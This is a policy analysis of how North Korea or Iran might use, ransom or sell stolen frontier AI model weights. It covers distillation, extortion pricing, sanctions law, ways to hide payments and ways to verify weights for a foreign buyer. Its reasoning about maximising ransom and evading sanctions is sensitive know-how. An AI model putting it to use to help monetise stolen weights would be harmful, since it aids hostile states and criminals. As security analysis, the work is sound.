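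The weights do not reveal most of these insights because training keeps only the final numbers. The file does not record which documents the developer chose, which experiments failed or how the developer graded the model's answers in later training. Different methods could produce similar weights, and nobody knows how to reconstruct the training process from them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them, but far from a complete recipe.

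The missing know-how matters because methods improve quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a developer could match a two-year-old model with an eighth of the original computing, but a thief who has only the old model would not benefit from that reduction.

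Neither North Korea nor Iran can train a frontier model, so finished weights would suit them better than even a complete training method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a training method is valuable only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to use it.

Some methods for improving a finished model need little computing, so a small team could apply them to a model it had downloaded. North Korea may already be learning such methods through its IT workers, whose jobs at AI companies 38 North describes as on-the-job training. An engineer who returns knowing how to improve models might do more for the country's AI industry than stolen weights that nobody there could have made.

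### A stolen model as teacher and research assistant

Stolen weights could help North Korea or Iran build an industry through distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes this as a cheap and efficient way to copy abilities. The stolen model could write thousands of worked examples in Korean or Persian, and engineers could use them to train a small model for factories or schools that have few chips.

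This takes modest computing power. In 2025 DeepSeek made small reasoning models by training existing models on about 800,000 examples. If each example were 5,000 tokens long, Ant's two servers could generate that many in five days.

Unlike a customer with an ordinary account, a thief could distill the model without the developer noticing the unusual number of requests and closing the account. The thief could also see the probability the model gave to every possible next token, instead of only the token it chose, which gives the student model more to learn from. But distillation does not require theft. The Institute for Law & AI points out that it usually relies on ordinary outputs, which anyone with an account can get. An open-weight model can also be the teacher and offers the same privacy and the same probabilities, so the only advantage of a stolen model over an open-weight one would be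 its higher quality.

A frontier model could also assist with research by explaining papers to young engineers, writing training code and suggesting why an experiment failed. This might be especially valuable in North Korea, where few scientists can ask a foreign colleague for advice. However, ideas still need testing, and most AI experiments need chips. A country with few servers would have to divide them between running the model and running experiments.

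### Gilli and Gilli on stolen weapon designs

In an older debate about whether states can catch up by stealing technology, Gilli and Gilli (2018) argued in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (*International Security*) that copying advanced weapons has become much harder. Germany built battleships comparable to Britain's before the First World War. A century later, China struggled to match American stealth fighters, despite extensive spying and far better access to foreign technology than Germany had.

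In *Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military Technological Superiority*, an interview with Gady (2019), Andrea and Mauro Gilli argued that modern weapons are so complex that an imitator needs an advanced industry before a design is of much use. Much of the knowledge is tacit, learned from experience and never written down, and it is spread across many engineers. Tiny mistakes can also be disastrous. An impurity in a turbine blade or a slightly wrong cooling hole can ruin an engine. Mauro Gilli said that China had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade and that its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests.

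This argument mostly fails for running a stolen model, because weights are the finished product, while a blueprint is only instructions for making one. A thief can copy the weights exactly at almost no cost, and the copy works as well as the original. Running the model still takes chips and engineers, but far fewer than the developer needed to make it.

The argument is much stronger for building a successor. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly describe AI know-how as scattered across code, documents and researchers' heads. The argument also applies to putting a stolen model into a weapon or command system. The Gillis stress that even a perfect component can cause trouble when it has to work with parts its designers never planned for. An army would have to connect the model to its own sensors, maps and radios, and learn when to distrust its answers.

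The Gillis' later article in The Diplomat, *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), adds that know-how does spread as a technology matures, though it had spread very slowly for stealth. It has spread much faster for language models, since the best open-weight models are only a few months behind the closed ones. This is consistent with the Gillis' theory, because the companies that have kept up are mostly Chinese and have the engineers and industry that the theory requires. North Korea and Iran benefit by downloading the open-weight models.

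Their skepticism about drones has held up less well. In 2019 Mauro Gilli told Gady that reliable drones were much harder to develop than most people admitted, and that fears of widespread drone war already looked "surreal". Between February and May 2026 Iran launched more than 2,800 missiles and drones at the United Arab Emirates alone, according to CSIS. Iran had designed the Shahed drone to be simple to produce and built it in large numbers, without matching America's best drones. A government that has succeeded with simple weapons may also be content with a free AI model that is good enough.

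## Ransom and extortion

A state that stole weights only for money could demand a ransom from the developer, and it would not need the chips or engineers to run the model. Hackers from both North Korea and Iran have extorted companies before, usually for far less than a frontier developer could afford.

### Locking data and threatening to publish it

Some extortionists encrypt a victim's files with software called ransomware and sell the key that unlocks them. Others copy the files and threaten to publish or sell them unless the victim pays. Many gangs do both to the same victim.

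Encrypting a frontier developer's weights for ransom would probably achieve little, because a popular model runs on thousands of servers, often in several companies' data centers, and a hacker would have to reach every copy. Ransomware could still disrupt the rest of the company, but that doesn't require stealing weights. A hacker who has stolen the weights would do better to threaten to publish them, which works even though the developer still has the model.

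A developer that pays a thief not to publish its weights has to rely on the thief's promise, unlike a hospital hit by ransomware, which can quickly check whether the key it bought unlocks its files.

### North Korea's ransoms

In May 2017 a program called WannaCry spread by itself between computers, locking files and demanding a few hundred dollars in bitcoin from each victim. It infected about 300,000 computers in at least 150 countries, according to the *Updated Advisory on Potential Sanctions Risks for Facilitating Ransomware Payments* (2021) from OFAC, the US Treasury office that enforces sanctions. OFAC links the attack to the Lazarus Group, which it says North Korea sponsors.

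WannaCry caused damage estimated in the billions of dollars, but the bitcoin addresses that received the ransoms held only about $140,000 when somebody emptied them in August 2017. Extortionists earn little once victims stop believing that payment works. WannaCry had no reliable way to tell which victims had paid, so many who did never got their files back, and security experts soon advised against paying.

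North Korea's later ransomware was more selective. From 2021, hackers from the Reconnaissance General Bureau used a program called Maui to lock the computers of American hospitals. One hospital, in Kansas, paid about $100,000. In July 2024 US prosecutors charged one of the hackers, Rim Jong Hyok, who has not stood trial. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Government Hacker Charged for Involvement in Ransomware Attacks*, launderers in Hong Kong converted some of the ransom money into Chinese yuan, which someone withdrew from a cash machine beside a bridge to North Korea. The hackers also spent ransom money on rented servers, which they used to attack targets including two US Air Force bases, defense contractors in three countries and a Chinese energy company.

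Maui was therefore a state operation, but it was apparently meant to pay a spy unit's expenses rather than support the national budget. US agencies say the unit, known as Andariel, mainly targets defense, aerospace, nuclear and engineering organizations and funds this work with ransoms from health care organizations, according to ASHE's *North Korean hacker indicted for allegedly extorting U.S. hospitals*. The total it collected is not public, but American authorities seized about $614,000 in ransoms and related funds.

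The charges did not end the attacks. IntelFusions' *North Korea's hacking machine is bigger than Lazarus* (2026) summarizes research by two security companies, which found that Andariel worked with the criminal ransomware gang Play in 2024. Another North Korean group, Moonstone Sleet, used its own ransomware that year and rented ransomware from a second gang in 2025. In February 2026 the security company Symantec reported in *North Korean Lazarus Group Now Working With Medusa Ransomware* that North Korean hackers had used a third gang's ransomware, Medusa, against a target in the Middle East. They had also tried and failed to extort an American health care organization.

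These ransoms are small. Symantec puts Medusa's average demand at $260,000, based on a few months of attacks that may not all have been North Korean. *North Korean cybercriminals linked to $352M heist from crypto exchange Bitget* (Reddy, 2026) reports that hackers took $351.6 million from the exchange in September 2026, more than 1,300 times that average, and that the company's head blamed North Korea.

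### IT workers who extort their employers

North Korea's IT workers are a closer precedent for extortion over stolen weights, because they steal company secrets and threaten to publish them. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Conducting Data Extortion* (January 2025) warned that workers, after being discovered by their employers, were holding stolen data and code for ransom. Some had published a company's code. Others had copied whole code repositories to their personal accounts. Ordinary programmers sometimes do this too, so an employer might not notice anything wrong.

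A month earlier, prosecutors had charged 14 North Koreans over a scheme that placed IT workers in American companies and earned at least $88 million in about six years. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Fourteen North Korean Nationals Indicted* describes extortion as a supplement to wages, but does not give its share of the total. When one employer refused to pay, the worker published the company's information, and the company suffered hundreds of thousands of dollars in damage.

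The scheme as a whole was a state operation, since North Korea controlled the workers' companies and the money ultimately went to its government. It is less clear who decided on the extortion. Managers ordered some workers to earn at least $10,000 a month, so a worker who had just lost a job may have threatened the employer to meet the target. A worker at an AI company could make the same kind of threat using any files they could access.

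Paying a ransom might not stop North Korea from using what its workers stole. 38 North reports that North Korean workers at AI companies steal technology, sometimes extort the employer, and then pass the technology on for use in the country's own AI projects. The government could do the same with model weights, even if the developer paid the full ransom.

### Iranian hackers, for the state and for themselves

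The closest precedent from Iran is the 2017 extortion of HBO, the American television company. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Acting Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Charges Against Iranian National*), a hacker named Behzad Mesri got in through employees' accounts and stole scripts, unaired episodes and other files. On 23 July he told executives that he had 1.5 terabytes of data (about the size of Kimi K3's weights) and demanded $5.5 million in bitcoin. Three days later he raised the demand to $6 million. He set a deadline of 29 July and began leaking the files on 30 July.

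According to a November 2017 news report, HBO offered him $250,000 as a "bug bounty", the kind of reward companies pay to people who report security flaws. His threat to publish was real, but the offer was about 4 percent of his demand, and it is unclear whether HBO meant to pay or was playing for time.

Prosecutors said in 2017 that Mesri had previously hacked for the Iranian military, but they did not say the military was behind the extortion. In August 2026 they tied him and five others involved in the HBO hack to the Mabna Institute, an Iranian company. Their announcement, reproduced in Iran Watch's *17 Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign* (2026), says that Mabna's hackers carried out many of their intrusions for the Revolutionary Guard and also sold stolen academic papers to Iranian customers. It does not say that the Guard ordered the HBO extortion, so the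 hackers may have done it for their own profit.

Better evidence of private gain comes from *Iran-based Cyber Actors Enabling Ransomware Attacks on US Organizations* (2024), a joint warning from the FBI, the Defense Department and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. It describes a group, often called Pioneer Kitten, that stole sensitive data for the Iranian government. The group also gave three ransomware gangs access to networks it had broken into, helped them lock the victims' computers and took a percentage of the ransoms. The FBI thinks Tehran probably had not approved the ransomware work, because the hackers had expressed concern that their government was monitoring their cryptocurrency.

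Other cases are similarly mixed:

- **SamSam.** Two Iranians hit more than 200 institutions with this ransomware, including the city governments of Atlanta and Newark, according to The Times of Israel. Prosecutors put the ransoms at more than $6 million. The U.S. Department of Justice says the pair used bitcoin exchangers in Iran, which is not evidence that the state was involved.
- **Three men at private technology companies.** Between 2020 and 2022 they demanded up to hundreds of thousands of dollars from victims that included a women's shelter. The US Treasury described them as part of Tehran's malicious cyber activity, according to The Algemeiner's *US Charges Three Iranians for Ransomware Attacks on Women’s Shelter, Businesses*.
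- **Two hackers who worked for the government "sometimes".** This is the wording of the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Iranian Nationals Charged in Cyber Theft Campaign*.

An Iranian agency that stole weights might find it hard to control what happened next. The agency might want to use the model in secret, but a contractor with a copy of the file could ruin that plan by demanding a ransom of several million dollars.

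Iranian hackers also make demands that have little to do with money. In late 2020 Pioneer Kitten ran a campaign called Pay2Key that looked like extortion, but the FBI thinks its real purpose was to undermine Israel's cybersecurity. *Iran-Linked MuddyWater Poses as Ransomware Gang to Mask Espionage* (Palmer, June 2026) reported that an Iranian espionage group pretended to be a ransomware gang to hide its spying. If Iranian hackers sent a developer a ransom demand, they might be planning to publish the weights anyway, or using the demand to disguise a theft for intelligence purposes.

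### What a developer would pay

A thief can easily prove that it has the weights by sending the developer a small piece of the file to compare with the original. But it can't prove that it has deleted every copy, because it could have kept one on a hidden hard drive. In other data thefts, copies have survived after victims paid. When British police took over the servers of the LockBit ransomware gang in February 2024, they found data from victims who had paid. PowerSchool, an American company that makes software for schools, paid hackers after a breach in December 2024 and saw a video that supposedly showed them deleting the data. Five months later, extortionists were threatening individual school districts with the same data.

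A developer that cares only about its own losses should pay no more than:

highest payment = loss from release × (chance of release if it refuses − chance of release if it pays)

If the victim refuses to pay, the thief might not publish the weights, because doing so would also give the model to the thief's enemies and end any advantage from having a private copy. The weights might still get out after a payment, because the thief could demand more money, sell a copy or lose control of one.

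Suppose a developer earns $1 billion a month in profit from its newest model, and publishing the weights would cost it 10 percent of that profit until a free model catches up, four months after the newest model's release. The loss is only 10 percent because most customers would still want a reliable service, and few companies would risk running a stolen model. The chance that the thief publishes the weights is 60 percent if the developer refuses to pay and 35 percent if it pays, so paying reduces the risk by 25 percentage points. The last column of the table shows the result for a thief the developer trusts much less.

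| Age of the model at the time of the demand | Loss from release | Highest payment if it cuts the risk by 25 points | Highest payment if it cuts the risk by 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just released | $400 million | $100 million | $20 million |
| 1 month | $300 million | $75 million | $15 million |
| 2 months | $200 million | $50 million | $10 million |
| 3 months | $100 million | $25 million | $5 million |
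| 4 months | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A thief that took the weights a month after release and demanded money at once could hope for up to $75 million, equal to the largest ransom payment publicly known in 2024. All the inputs to this figure are guesses, and the fall in risk is the hardest to estimate. Negotiation would probably lower the figure, since the developer has no reason to pay the full amount if the thief would accept less.

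The example leaves out some losses that a release could cause. Hackers could use the published model to attack the public, and victims might sue the developer. Those losses could continue long after free models matched the stolen one, so the most the developer would pay might not fall to zero. But paying one thief encourages others, which is a reason to offer less.

The developer could try to give the thief a reason to keep its promise not to publish the weights by paying in installments, for example $10 million for each month in which nobody publishes them. That incentive would last until the final payment. Paying this way might suit weights better than most stolen data, because the developer needs them kept private for only a few months. But installments would not stop the thief from using the model secretly, and each payment would give investigators another chance to trace the money.

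A developer that paid a ransom to protect its sales would therefore do nothing to stop a hostile state from using the model for hacking, which is probably the danger that worries governments most.

### Sanctions law and the US government

American law makes such a ransom payment much riskier. Americans generally may not do business with North Korea, Iran or anyone on the Treasury's list of sanctioned people and groups, which has included the North Korean hacking groups Lazarus and Andariel since 2019. The prohibition also covers anyone who helps with a payment, including banks, insurers and companies that negotiate with hackers. Liability is strict, which means the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) can fine a company that did not know, and had no reason to know, who was receiving the money.

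The main law behind these sanctions allows civil fines of up to twice the value of a prohibited payment. If the developer in the example expected the full fine, a $25 million ransom would cost it $75 million in total, so the largest ransom worth paying after one month would fall from $75 million to $25 million. An executive who knowingly broke the law could also go to prison, and avoiding lost sales would not make up for that.

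A victim can ask OFAC for permission to pay a ransom. OFAC reviews each request individually, but with a presumption that it will refuse. If a payment violates sanctions, OFAC treats a prompt and complete report to the authorities as a strong reason for leniency, and a company that reports and cooperates is more likely to get a private warning than a public fine. This guidance dates from 2021 and is not law, but because of it a developer's lawyers would probably insist on calling the FBI before anyone answered the thief.

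Sanctions on Iran are less clear than those on North Korea because the June 2026 deal temporarily waived some of them. But a general waiver would not necessarily cover a payment to hackers whom the Treasury had sanctioned individually. In August the Treasury sanctioned more hackers linked to Iran's intelligence ministry over breaches of American infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *U.S. Sanctions Iran-Linked Hackers Behind Critical Infrastructure Breaches* (2026).

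The government would have its own interests after a theft of frontier weights. It might want the developer to keep the thief talking while investigators looked for the servers. It might also forbid a ransom that the company was willing to pay, because the money could fund more hacking, as it did in the Maui case. But if officials thought publishing the weights would be dangerous enough, they could permit a payment to give defenders a few months to fix their software. There is no public precedent for this decision.

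### The cost of revealing the theft

A developer that had not noticed the theft would learn of it from a ransom demand, then look for the way the thief got in and close it. Losing that access could hurt a state more than the ransom would help it, since staying ahead of free models would take repeated thefts. An agency with lasting access to a developer's network would therefore have good reason not to reveal it by demanding a ransom.

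The developer could also warn likely targets and use its own copy of the model to find and fix software flaws before the thief exploited them. The thief would keep the model but gain less from it. By the earlier estimate, North Korea's hackers would gain about $75 million to $236 million if a stolen model let them take 10 percent more cryptocurrency. If a ransom demand prompted defenses that halved this gain, they would lose roughly $38 million to $118 million. A $25 million ransom would not cover that loss, and even $75 million might not.

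A ransom demand can also expose the people behind it. The Kansas hospital that paid the Maui hackers $100,000 reported the attack to the FBI, which identified the ransomware and traced the payment to launderers in China. This led to the seizures and the charges against Rim, and gave investigators a trail to the hackers' agency.

These drawbacks matter less to a thief who cannot use the model. A contractor in Tehran with no servers to run it on has no secret operation to protect, and neither does an IT worker who has already lost their job. Extortion is therefore more likely to appeal to individual hackers than to an intelligence agency that has chips and a list of targets.

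### Ways around the obstacles

Victims sometimes pay despite the law. American hospitals paid the Maui hackers even though the United States had already sanctioned both North Korea and Andariel. But the hospitals probably did not know who was behind the attack, and they needed their computers back to treat patients. A frontier developer would have neither excuse, because its security staff and the FBI would try to identify the thief, and its service would still be running.

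A state can make it harder for the victim to know whom it is paying. Pioneer Kitten hid its nationality even from the gangs it worked with, so their victims were unlikely to learn it. North Korean hackers could demand a ransom for weights under the name of a gang like Medusa, but the gang would want a share. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, two Americans and a partner who used another gang's ransomware, ALPHV BlackCat, kept 80 percent of a ransom of about $1.2 million. At that rate, North Korea would keep $60 million of a $75 million ransom. It would also have to trust the gang not to copy the weights or reveal who supplied them.

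Victims' advisers may also hide payments. In October 2026, *MonsterCloud Owner Charged With Secretly Paying Ransomware Demands* (Paganini, 2026) reported charges against the owner of a company that offered to recover locked data. He allegedly paid the hackers without telling his clients, then billed the clients millions for the supposed recovery. A developer could in principle hire such a company and avoid asking questions. But OFAC's rules also apply to intermediaries, and because liability is strict, not knowing about the payment is not a complete defense. A secret payment of tens of millions of dollars would also attract much more attention than one of a few hundred thousand.

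A thief could instead use the model first and demand the ransom later, when it had less to lose from revealing the theft, but the ransom would shrink in the meantime. In the example, each month of waiting lowers the most the developer would pay by $25 million. A month of secret use would bring North Korea about $17 million if its hackers normally stole $2 billion a year, or about $53 million if they normally stole $6.3 billion. Waiting would therefore be profitable only if they were already stealing on a very large scale. The model would also stay useful for hacking for six to seven months after its release, while the developer's commercial reason to pay would disappear after four, so a thief that waited until it had finished with the model could get almost no ransom.

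North Korea or Iran could still demand payment to keep quiet about the theft itself, which might embarrass the developer long after the model was out of date. In 2016 Uber paid two hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty program and had them agree to keep a large data breach secret. The breach became public the next year, and in 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief of covering it up. An AI developer's executives would probably know about that case, and paying a sanctioned state would carry additional risk.

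## Sale or barter to other states

A foreign government would in some ways be easier to sell to than the developer. It would not report the offer to the FBI, American sanctions law would not stop its spies from paying, and a quiet sale would not alert the developer to the theft. The seller could also keep using its own copy. No state is publicly known to have sold stolen model weights to another, so outsiders can only infer the likely buyers and prices from what governments need and what North Korea and Iran have sold before.

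### Who might buy

The table compares the possible buyers. The entries are rough judgments.

| Possible buyer | Chips | Best AI it can get otherwise | Ability to steal weights itself | Likely interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Limited | Open-weight models | Strong | Moderate |
| China | Many | Its own models | Strong | Low for a released model, higher for an unreleased one |
| Iran, from North Korea | Few | Open-weight models | Moderate | Moderate, but short of money |
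| North Korea, from Iran | Few | Open-weight models | Moderate or strong | Low |
| Smaller states | Mostly few | Commercial services and open-weight models | Mostly weak | Low |

Russia is the most plausible buyer. It is at war, spies on a large scale, has no developer near the frontier and already trades weapons with North Korea and Iran. Its hackers are good enough to attempt the theft themselves, but Russia might still buy if North Korea got the weights first, perhaps through an IT worker at an AI company. Buying would also leave North Korea to take most of the blame. Dave Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, argues that Russia has too few GPUs to compete with OpenAI by selling public access to a stolen model. This shortage would limit how widely Russia used the model, but an intelligence agency would need only a few servers.

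China could probably get the most out of stolen weights, because it has far more chips and AI engineers than the other candidates. But its companies are only a few months behind the frontier, and its hackers could also try to steal weights themselves. China might be more interested in a model that an American developer had not yet released, or in training code stolen along with the weights, which North Korea could make little use of. China might also get the model without paying, because if North Korea ran it on Chinese servers, whoever operated them could copy it.

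North Korea might sell stolen weights to Iran, which has bought its missiles for decades and could use a private frontier model in a war. But Iran would have trouble paying. A price of $100 million would take most of the $115.6 million that its government set aside for AI in 2025, and rebuilding after the airstrikes has added many other expenses. Iran is less likely to sell weights to North Korea. North Korea has the money, but its hackers steal far more than Iran's do and would probably try to take the weights themselves.

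Most smaller states need stolen weights less than Iran does, because they can pay for commercial AI services. Some also have offers of help from larger countries. In July 2026, Russia, China and more than 25 other countries agreed to set up a world organization for AI cooperation (Sputnik, *Russia, China, 25 More States Sign Agreement to Create World AI Cooperation*, 2026). Russian and African leaders adopted their own declaration on AI in October (Одиноков, *Россия и страны Африки заключили соглашение о сотрудничестве в сфере ИИ*, 2026). These agreements may deliver little, but smaller states can also use free models. A rich Gulf state would have enough chips to run a stolen model, but it would risk losing American permission to import more.

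A small security service that wants to break into phones would also get more from a finished hacking tool than from a model it has to run itself. North Korea could use the stolen model to find software flaws to sell. The buyer would need no AI chips, and North Korea would not have to hand over the weights.

### Banerjee's $100 million

Banerjee suggests that another country might pay more than $100 million for stolen weights. This is a rough guess in an informal post, which Banerjee dictated in seven minutes and polished for an hour. The post also gives three reasons to doubt that the weights are worth much:

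- If free models are only a couple of months behind, a stolen one adds little.
- The buyer could not make money by selling public access, because the developer could offer it more cheaply.
- The weights reveal few of the methods needed to build another model.

The first reason applies to every buyer. The second matters little to a spy agency, which would keep the model to itself, and the third matters mainly to China, the only potential buyer that could build a frontier model.

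A price of $100 million is possible for a buyer that could use the model as profitably as North Korea, if its copy stayed ahead of free models in hacking for 4.5 months. By the earlier estimate, a stolen model that let North Korea's hackers take 10 percent more cryptocurrency would earn them $75 million to $236 million in that time. If negotiations took two months, the buyer's advantage would last 2.5 months, and it should pay only about $56 million. Russia would mostly gain intelligence, which is hard to value in dollars.

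An unreleased model could be worth more than a released one. Banerjee thinks the case for theft is strongest for a model that greatly speeds up AI research, since it could help a country that is behind overtake the leaders. He assumes that only countries racing to build advanced AI would buy weights, which among the candidate buyers mainly means China.

$100 million is small compared with the billions North Korea's hackers steal in cryptocurrency. A sale therefore seems a weak reason to attempt a difficult theft, but North Korea could earn extra income by selling a model it had stolen for its own use.

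### Proving what is in the file

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that buyers of information do not know what it is worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay. A small piece of a weights file looks like meaningless numbers, and a foreign government would have no original to compare it with. Running the whole model would show what it can do, but the buyer would then have a copy.

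Arrow expected buyers in this position to rely on the average value of similar information. *Conditional Recall* adds that sellers with something valuable may then leave the market, because the average price is too low for them. If genuine weights are worth $100 million to Russia but half of all such offers are fraudulent, Russia should pay no more than $50 million. A thief with genuine weights might still accept that price, because it can sell a copy and keep using its own. It would lose only if the sale did more than $50 million of damage to its own operations, for example by exposing the theft.

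Leppälä (2013) argues in *Arrow's Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information* that buyers often know in advance whether information would be useful to them, so their doubts are about whether the seller has it and will hand it over. This fits a model already sold to the public much better than an unreleased one, since Russia could look up the public model's test scores or try it through a false account.

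The seller could let the buyer test the model before handing over the weights. This works better for a model than for an idea, because the buyer can see what a model does without getting its weights. Russian officers could bring software with flaws they already knew about and see how many the model found. They would have to check that the seller was not secretly passing their questions to a commercial service, perhaps by insisting on an offline demonstration. They would also want to avoid questions about real targets, because the seller would learn from them whom Russia was spying on.

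The seller would want to keep the test short, because the buyer could save the model's answers and use them to train its own model, getting part of what the seller was offering without paying for it. Even a good test would not prove that the file delivered later contained the same model, or that the seller had not tampered with it.

*Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024) proposes a different remedy, in which an AI agent inspects the information for the buyer and forgets it if the buyer decides not to pay. In a simulated market, inspection led to better results for buyers. Two spy agencies could in theory do something similar with a computer that tested the weights and then erased them, but each would have to trust that the other had not rigged the machine. *Conditional Recall* (2025) also discusses using a third party to hold the payment or the goods. Moscow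 and Pyongyang would have difficulty finding one they both trusted, and it might keep a copy of the weights.

### Keeping control of the copies

Arrow also pointed out that any one buyer can end the seller's monopoly, since copying information costs almost nothing. If North Korea sold weights to Russia, Russia could pass them to Iran, and North Korea would lose Iran as a customer. North Korea could also promise Russia the only copy and then sell another to China. Both sides would know about these risks, which would lower the price. A government that bought weights would have some reason not to resell them, because doing so would reduce its own advantage, but it might still share them with an ally.

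The buyer could also use the model against the seller. North Korean hackers have targeted Russian officials for years, and Russia presumably spies on North Korea too. A model that finds software flaws would help each country spy on the other.

North Korea could discourage a buyer from leaking a stolen model by promising it later models on the condition that it did not leak the first. But North Korea would have to steal a new model every few months to keep that promise, and a developer that discovered one theft would make the next one harder.

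Arrow argues that keeping information secret may also be unprofitable, because the owner may be less able to use it than others are. A country with few AI chips fits this description quite well. If North Korea could run only one or two copies of a model, it would gain less from secrecy than a richer thief would, so it would have more reason to sell the weights.

### Missiles, a reactor and artillery shells

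North Korea has a long record of selling sensitive technology to other sanctioned states. Kerr, Hildreth and Nikitin (2016) reviewed two decades of American intelligence assessments for the US Congress in *Iran-North Korea-Syria Ballistic Missile and Nuclear Cooperation*. They describe missile cooperation between North Korea and Iran as "significant and meaningful", but report no evidence of nuclear trade between the two. UN experts reported missile cooperation with Iran as recently as 2020, according to The Republic of Agora (2023).

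These sales show that North Korea is willing to sell forbidden technology and that Iran is willing to buy it. But missiles are easier to sell than weights. A seller can demonstrate a missile in a test launch without handing it over, and a buyer needs factories and engineers to copy it. Missiles also stay useful for decades.

North Korea could not control where its missile technology went. Iran developed its Shahab-3 from North Korea's Nodong missile. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Ballistic Missile Programs*, the US Defense Intelligence Agency reported in 2024 that the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, had weapons probably based on Iranian designs, including the Shahab-3. The technology took years of engineering to spread that far, but a buyer could pass on a weights file in a day.

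North Korea also helped Syria build a nuclear reactor, which Israel destroyed in 2007. Kerr and colleagues likewise report nuclear cooperation between North Korea and Syria. The United States publicly described North Korea's role in April 2008, but removed the country from its list of state sponsors of terrorism that October as part of nuclear negotiations. North Korea suffered little for helping Syria, so it might expect to get away with selling weights. The reactor was a large building that took years to construct, and Syria needed outside help to build it. A weights file is much easier to hide, and a buyer with good engineers would need little help from the seller.

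North Korea's arms trade with Russia is the most recent precedent. Russian defense minister Sergei Shoigu's visit to Pyongyang in July 2023 helped to start it, according to *Strategic Opportunism*, a study by the Polish institute PISM. North Korea sent Russia up to nine million artillery and rocket munitions in 2024, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *North Korea supplied Russia with 9 million shells and 100 ballistic missiles* (2025), which cites the sanctions monitoring team's first report. Russia took part in this trade even though it had voted for the UN sanctions that forbid it, so the sanctions would probably not stop it from buying weights. But Russia would need to buy a particular model only once, whereas it has to keep buying shells as it uses them up.

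### Stolen papers and network access

Iran's precedents involve stolen data, which is more like model weights than missiles are. The Mabna Institute, the Iranian company whose hackers worked for the Revolutionary Guard, allegedly broke into about 8,000 professors' accounts at 322 universities and took 31.5 terabytes of research and other academic material. According to the American charges published by Iran Watch, two websites sold the results inside Iran. Megapaper sold copies of the stolen material to customers that included public universities, and Gigapaper sold access to foreign university libraries through the professors' accounts. No court has tested these allegations.

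Megapaper is the closer parallel to selling weights, because its customers received files they could keep. Gigapaper was more like letting customers query a model. Papers differ from weights, though, in that a buyer can usually judge a paper from its title and abstract, and loses little if it proves useless. The case suggests that a contractor hired to steal for the state may also sell what it takes. It is not evidence that Iran sells stolen data to other governments, because the known customers were Iranian.

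The case also shows that what people spend on something can be a poor guide to the price of a stolen copy. American universities had spent more than $3.4 billion to obtain or access the stolen material, but prosecutors did not describe all of that as a loss from the theft (Defense One, 2026), and it is not what Megapaper's customers paid. Similarly, the hundreds of millions of dollars a developer spends on a model do not show what a foreign government would pay for stolen weights.

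According to CISA, the Iranian group Pioneer Kitten offered administrator-level control of hacked networks for sale on online marketplaces. Like model weights, this access loses value quickly. A buyer can test a stolen password by logging in, but the victim may change it the next day. The group later worked with ransomware gangs for a percentage of the ransoms, so the two sides did not have to agree in advance on what the access was worth. A seller of weights could ask for a share of any money stolen with the model, but it would have trouble checking the buyer's accounts, and spying would bring in no money to share.

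### Payment in fuel, chips and weapons

Sanctioned sellers often do better with goods than with money. Launderers may need more than a year to cash out the cryptocurrency that hackers stole from Binance in October 2026, a theft the FBI blames on North Korea. If North Korea sold model weights for another $100 million in cryptocurrency, that money would have to be laundered after the Binance funds, whereas fuel or air defense equipment would be useful on arrival.

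Russia already pays North Korea partly in goods. According to The Washington Times (2025), North Korean tankers collected more than a million barrels of refined petroleum from a Russian port between March and October 2024, although UN sanctions allow only 500,000 a year. At $100 a barrel, this fuel would be worth about as much as Banerjee's price for a model. Russia also sent at least one Pantsir air-defence vehicle. The American television station KVIA reports that Russia supplied electronic warfare systems and data on how North Korea's missiles had performed.

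Such data may be the best comparison for a trade in weights. Russia loses little by sharing it, North Korea could not easily buy it elsewhere, and it has no market price. Two governments that exchange favors like this don't need to agree on what a stolen model is worth in dollars. Outsiders would also struggle to notice one more favor in a trade that already includes troops, shells and fuel. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (2025) also lists banking ties between the two countries, so Russia could pay partly in money.

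Chips would be the most useful payment for a seller that wanted to run the model itself. At the highest asking price in Shenzhen in November 2026, $100 million would buy 29 B300 servers. China is a better source of these than Russia, which is short of chips itself. The buyer could instead host the model and give the seller access. North Korea would then not have to smuggle in chips, but the buyer could see how it used the model.

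Iran could pay North Korea in oil. An expert quoted by Fox News says Iran already pays for weapons with oil and cash. If Iran were the seller, it might want Russian weapons or help with nuclear power. Dubrovsky reports in *Russia And Iran Expand Nuclear Cooperation As International Oversight Weakens* that Russia is already building nuclear power plants in Iran and supplying fuel. But Russia has its own reasons to pursue these projects, and a model with a few months' lead would probably not change their terms much.

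Barter is also risky for the seller, which can hand over the weights in a day but may wait months for fuel and weapons. Once the buyer has the weights, it could stop delivering, and no court would enforce the deal. North Korea's best protection is that Russia still needs North Korean shells and soldiers. Iran has less leverage over Russia, which now makes its own version of the Shahed drone.

### AI agreements with Russia

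Russia has signed AI agreements with both North Korea and Iran. Its 2024 treaty with North Korea encourages joint research in AI and other fields, according to Interfax's *Russia-N. Korea strategic partnership treaty aims to protect int'l justice*. In October 2026, the Russian and North Korean education chiefs agreed to increase exchanges in AI, according to Sokolin's *North Korean, Russian education chiefs agree to boost exchanges in AI* (2026).

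*Russia, North Korea signed agreement on protecting classified information* (Bremer, 2026) reports that Russia's Federal Security Service and North Korea's State Intelligence Bureau have agreed to protect each other's secrets, up to Russia's highest level of classification. The two countries could secretly sell or share a stolen model under this agreement. But the war in Ukraine gives them plenty of other secrets to protect, so the agreement is only weak evidence that they want to trade AI.

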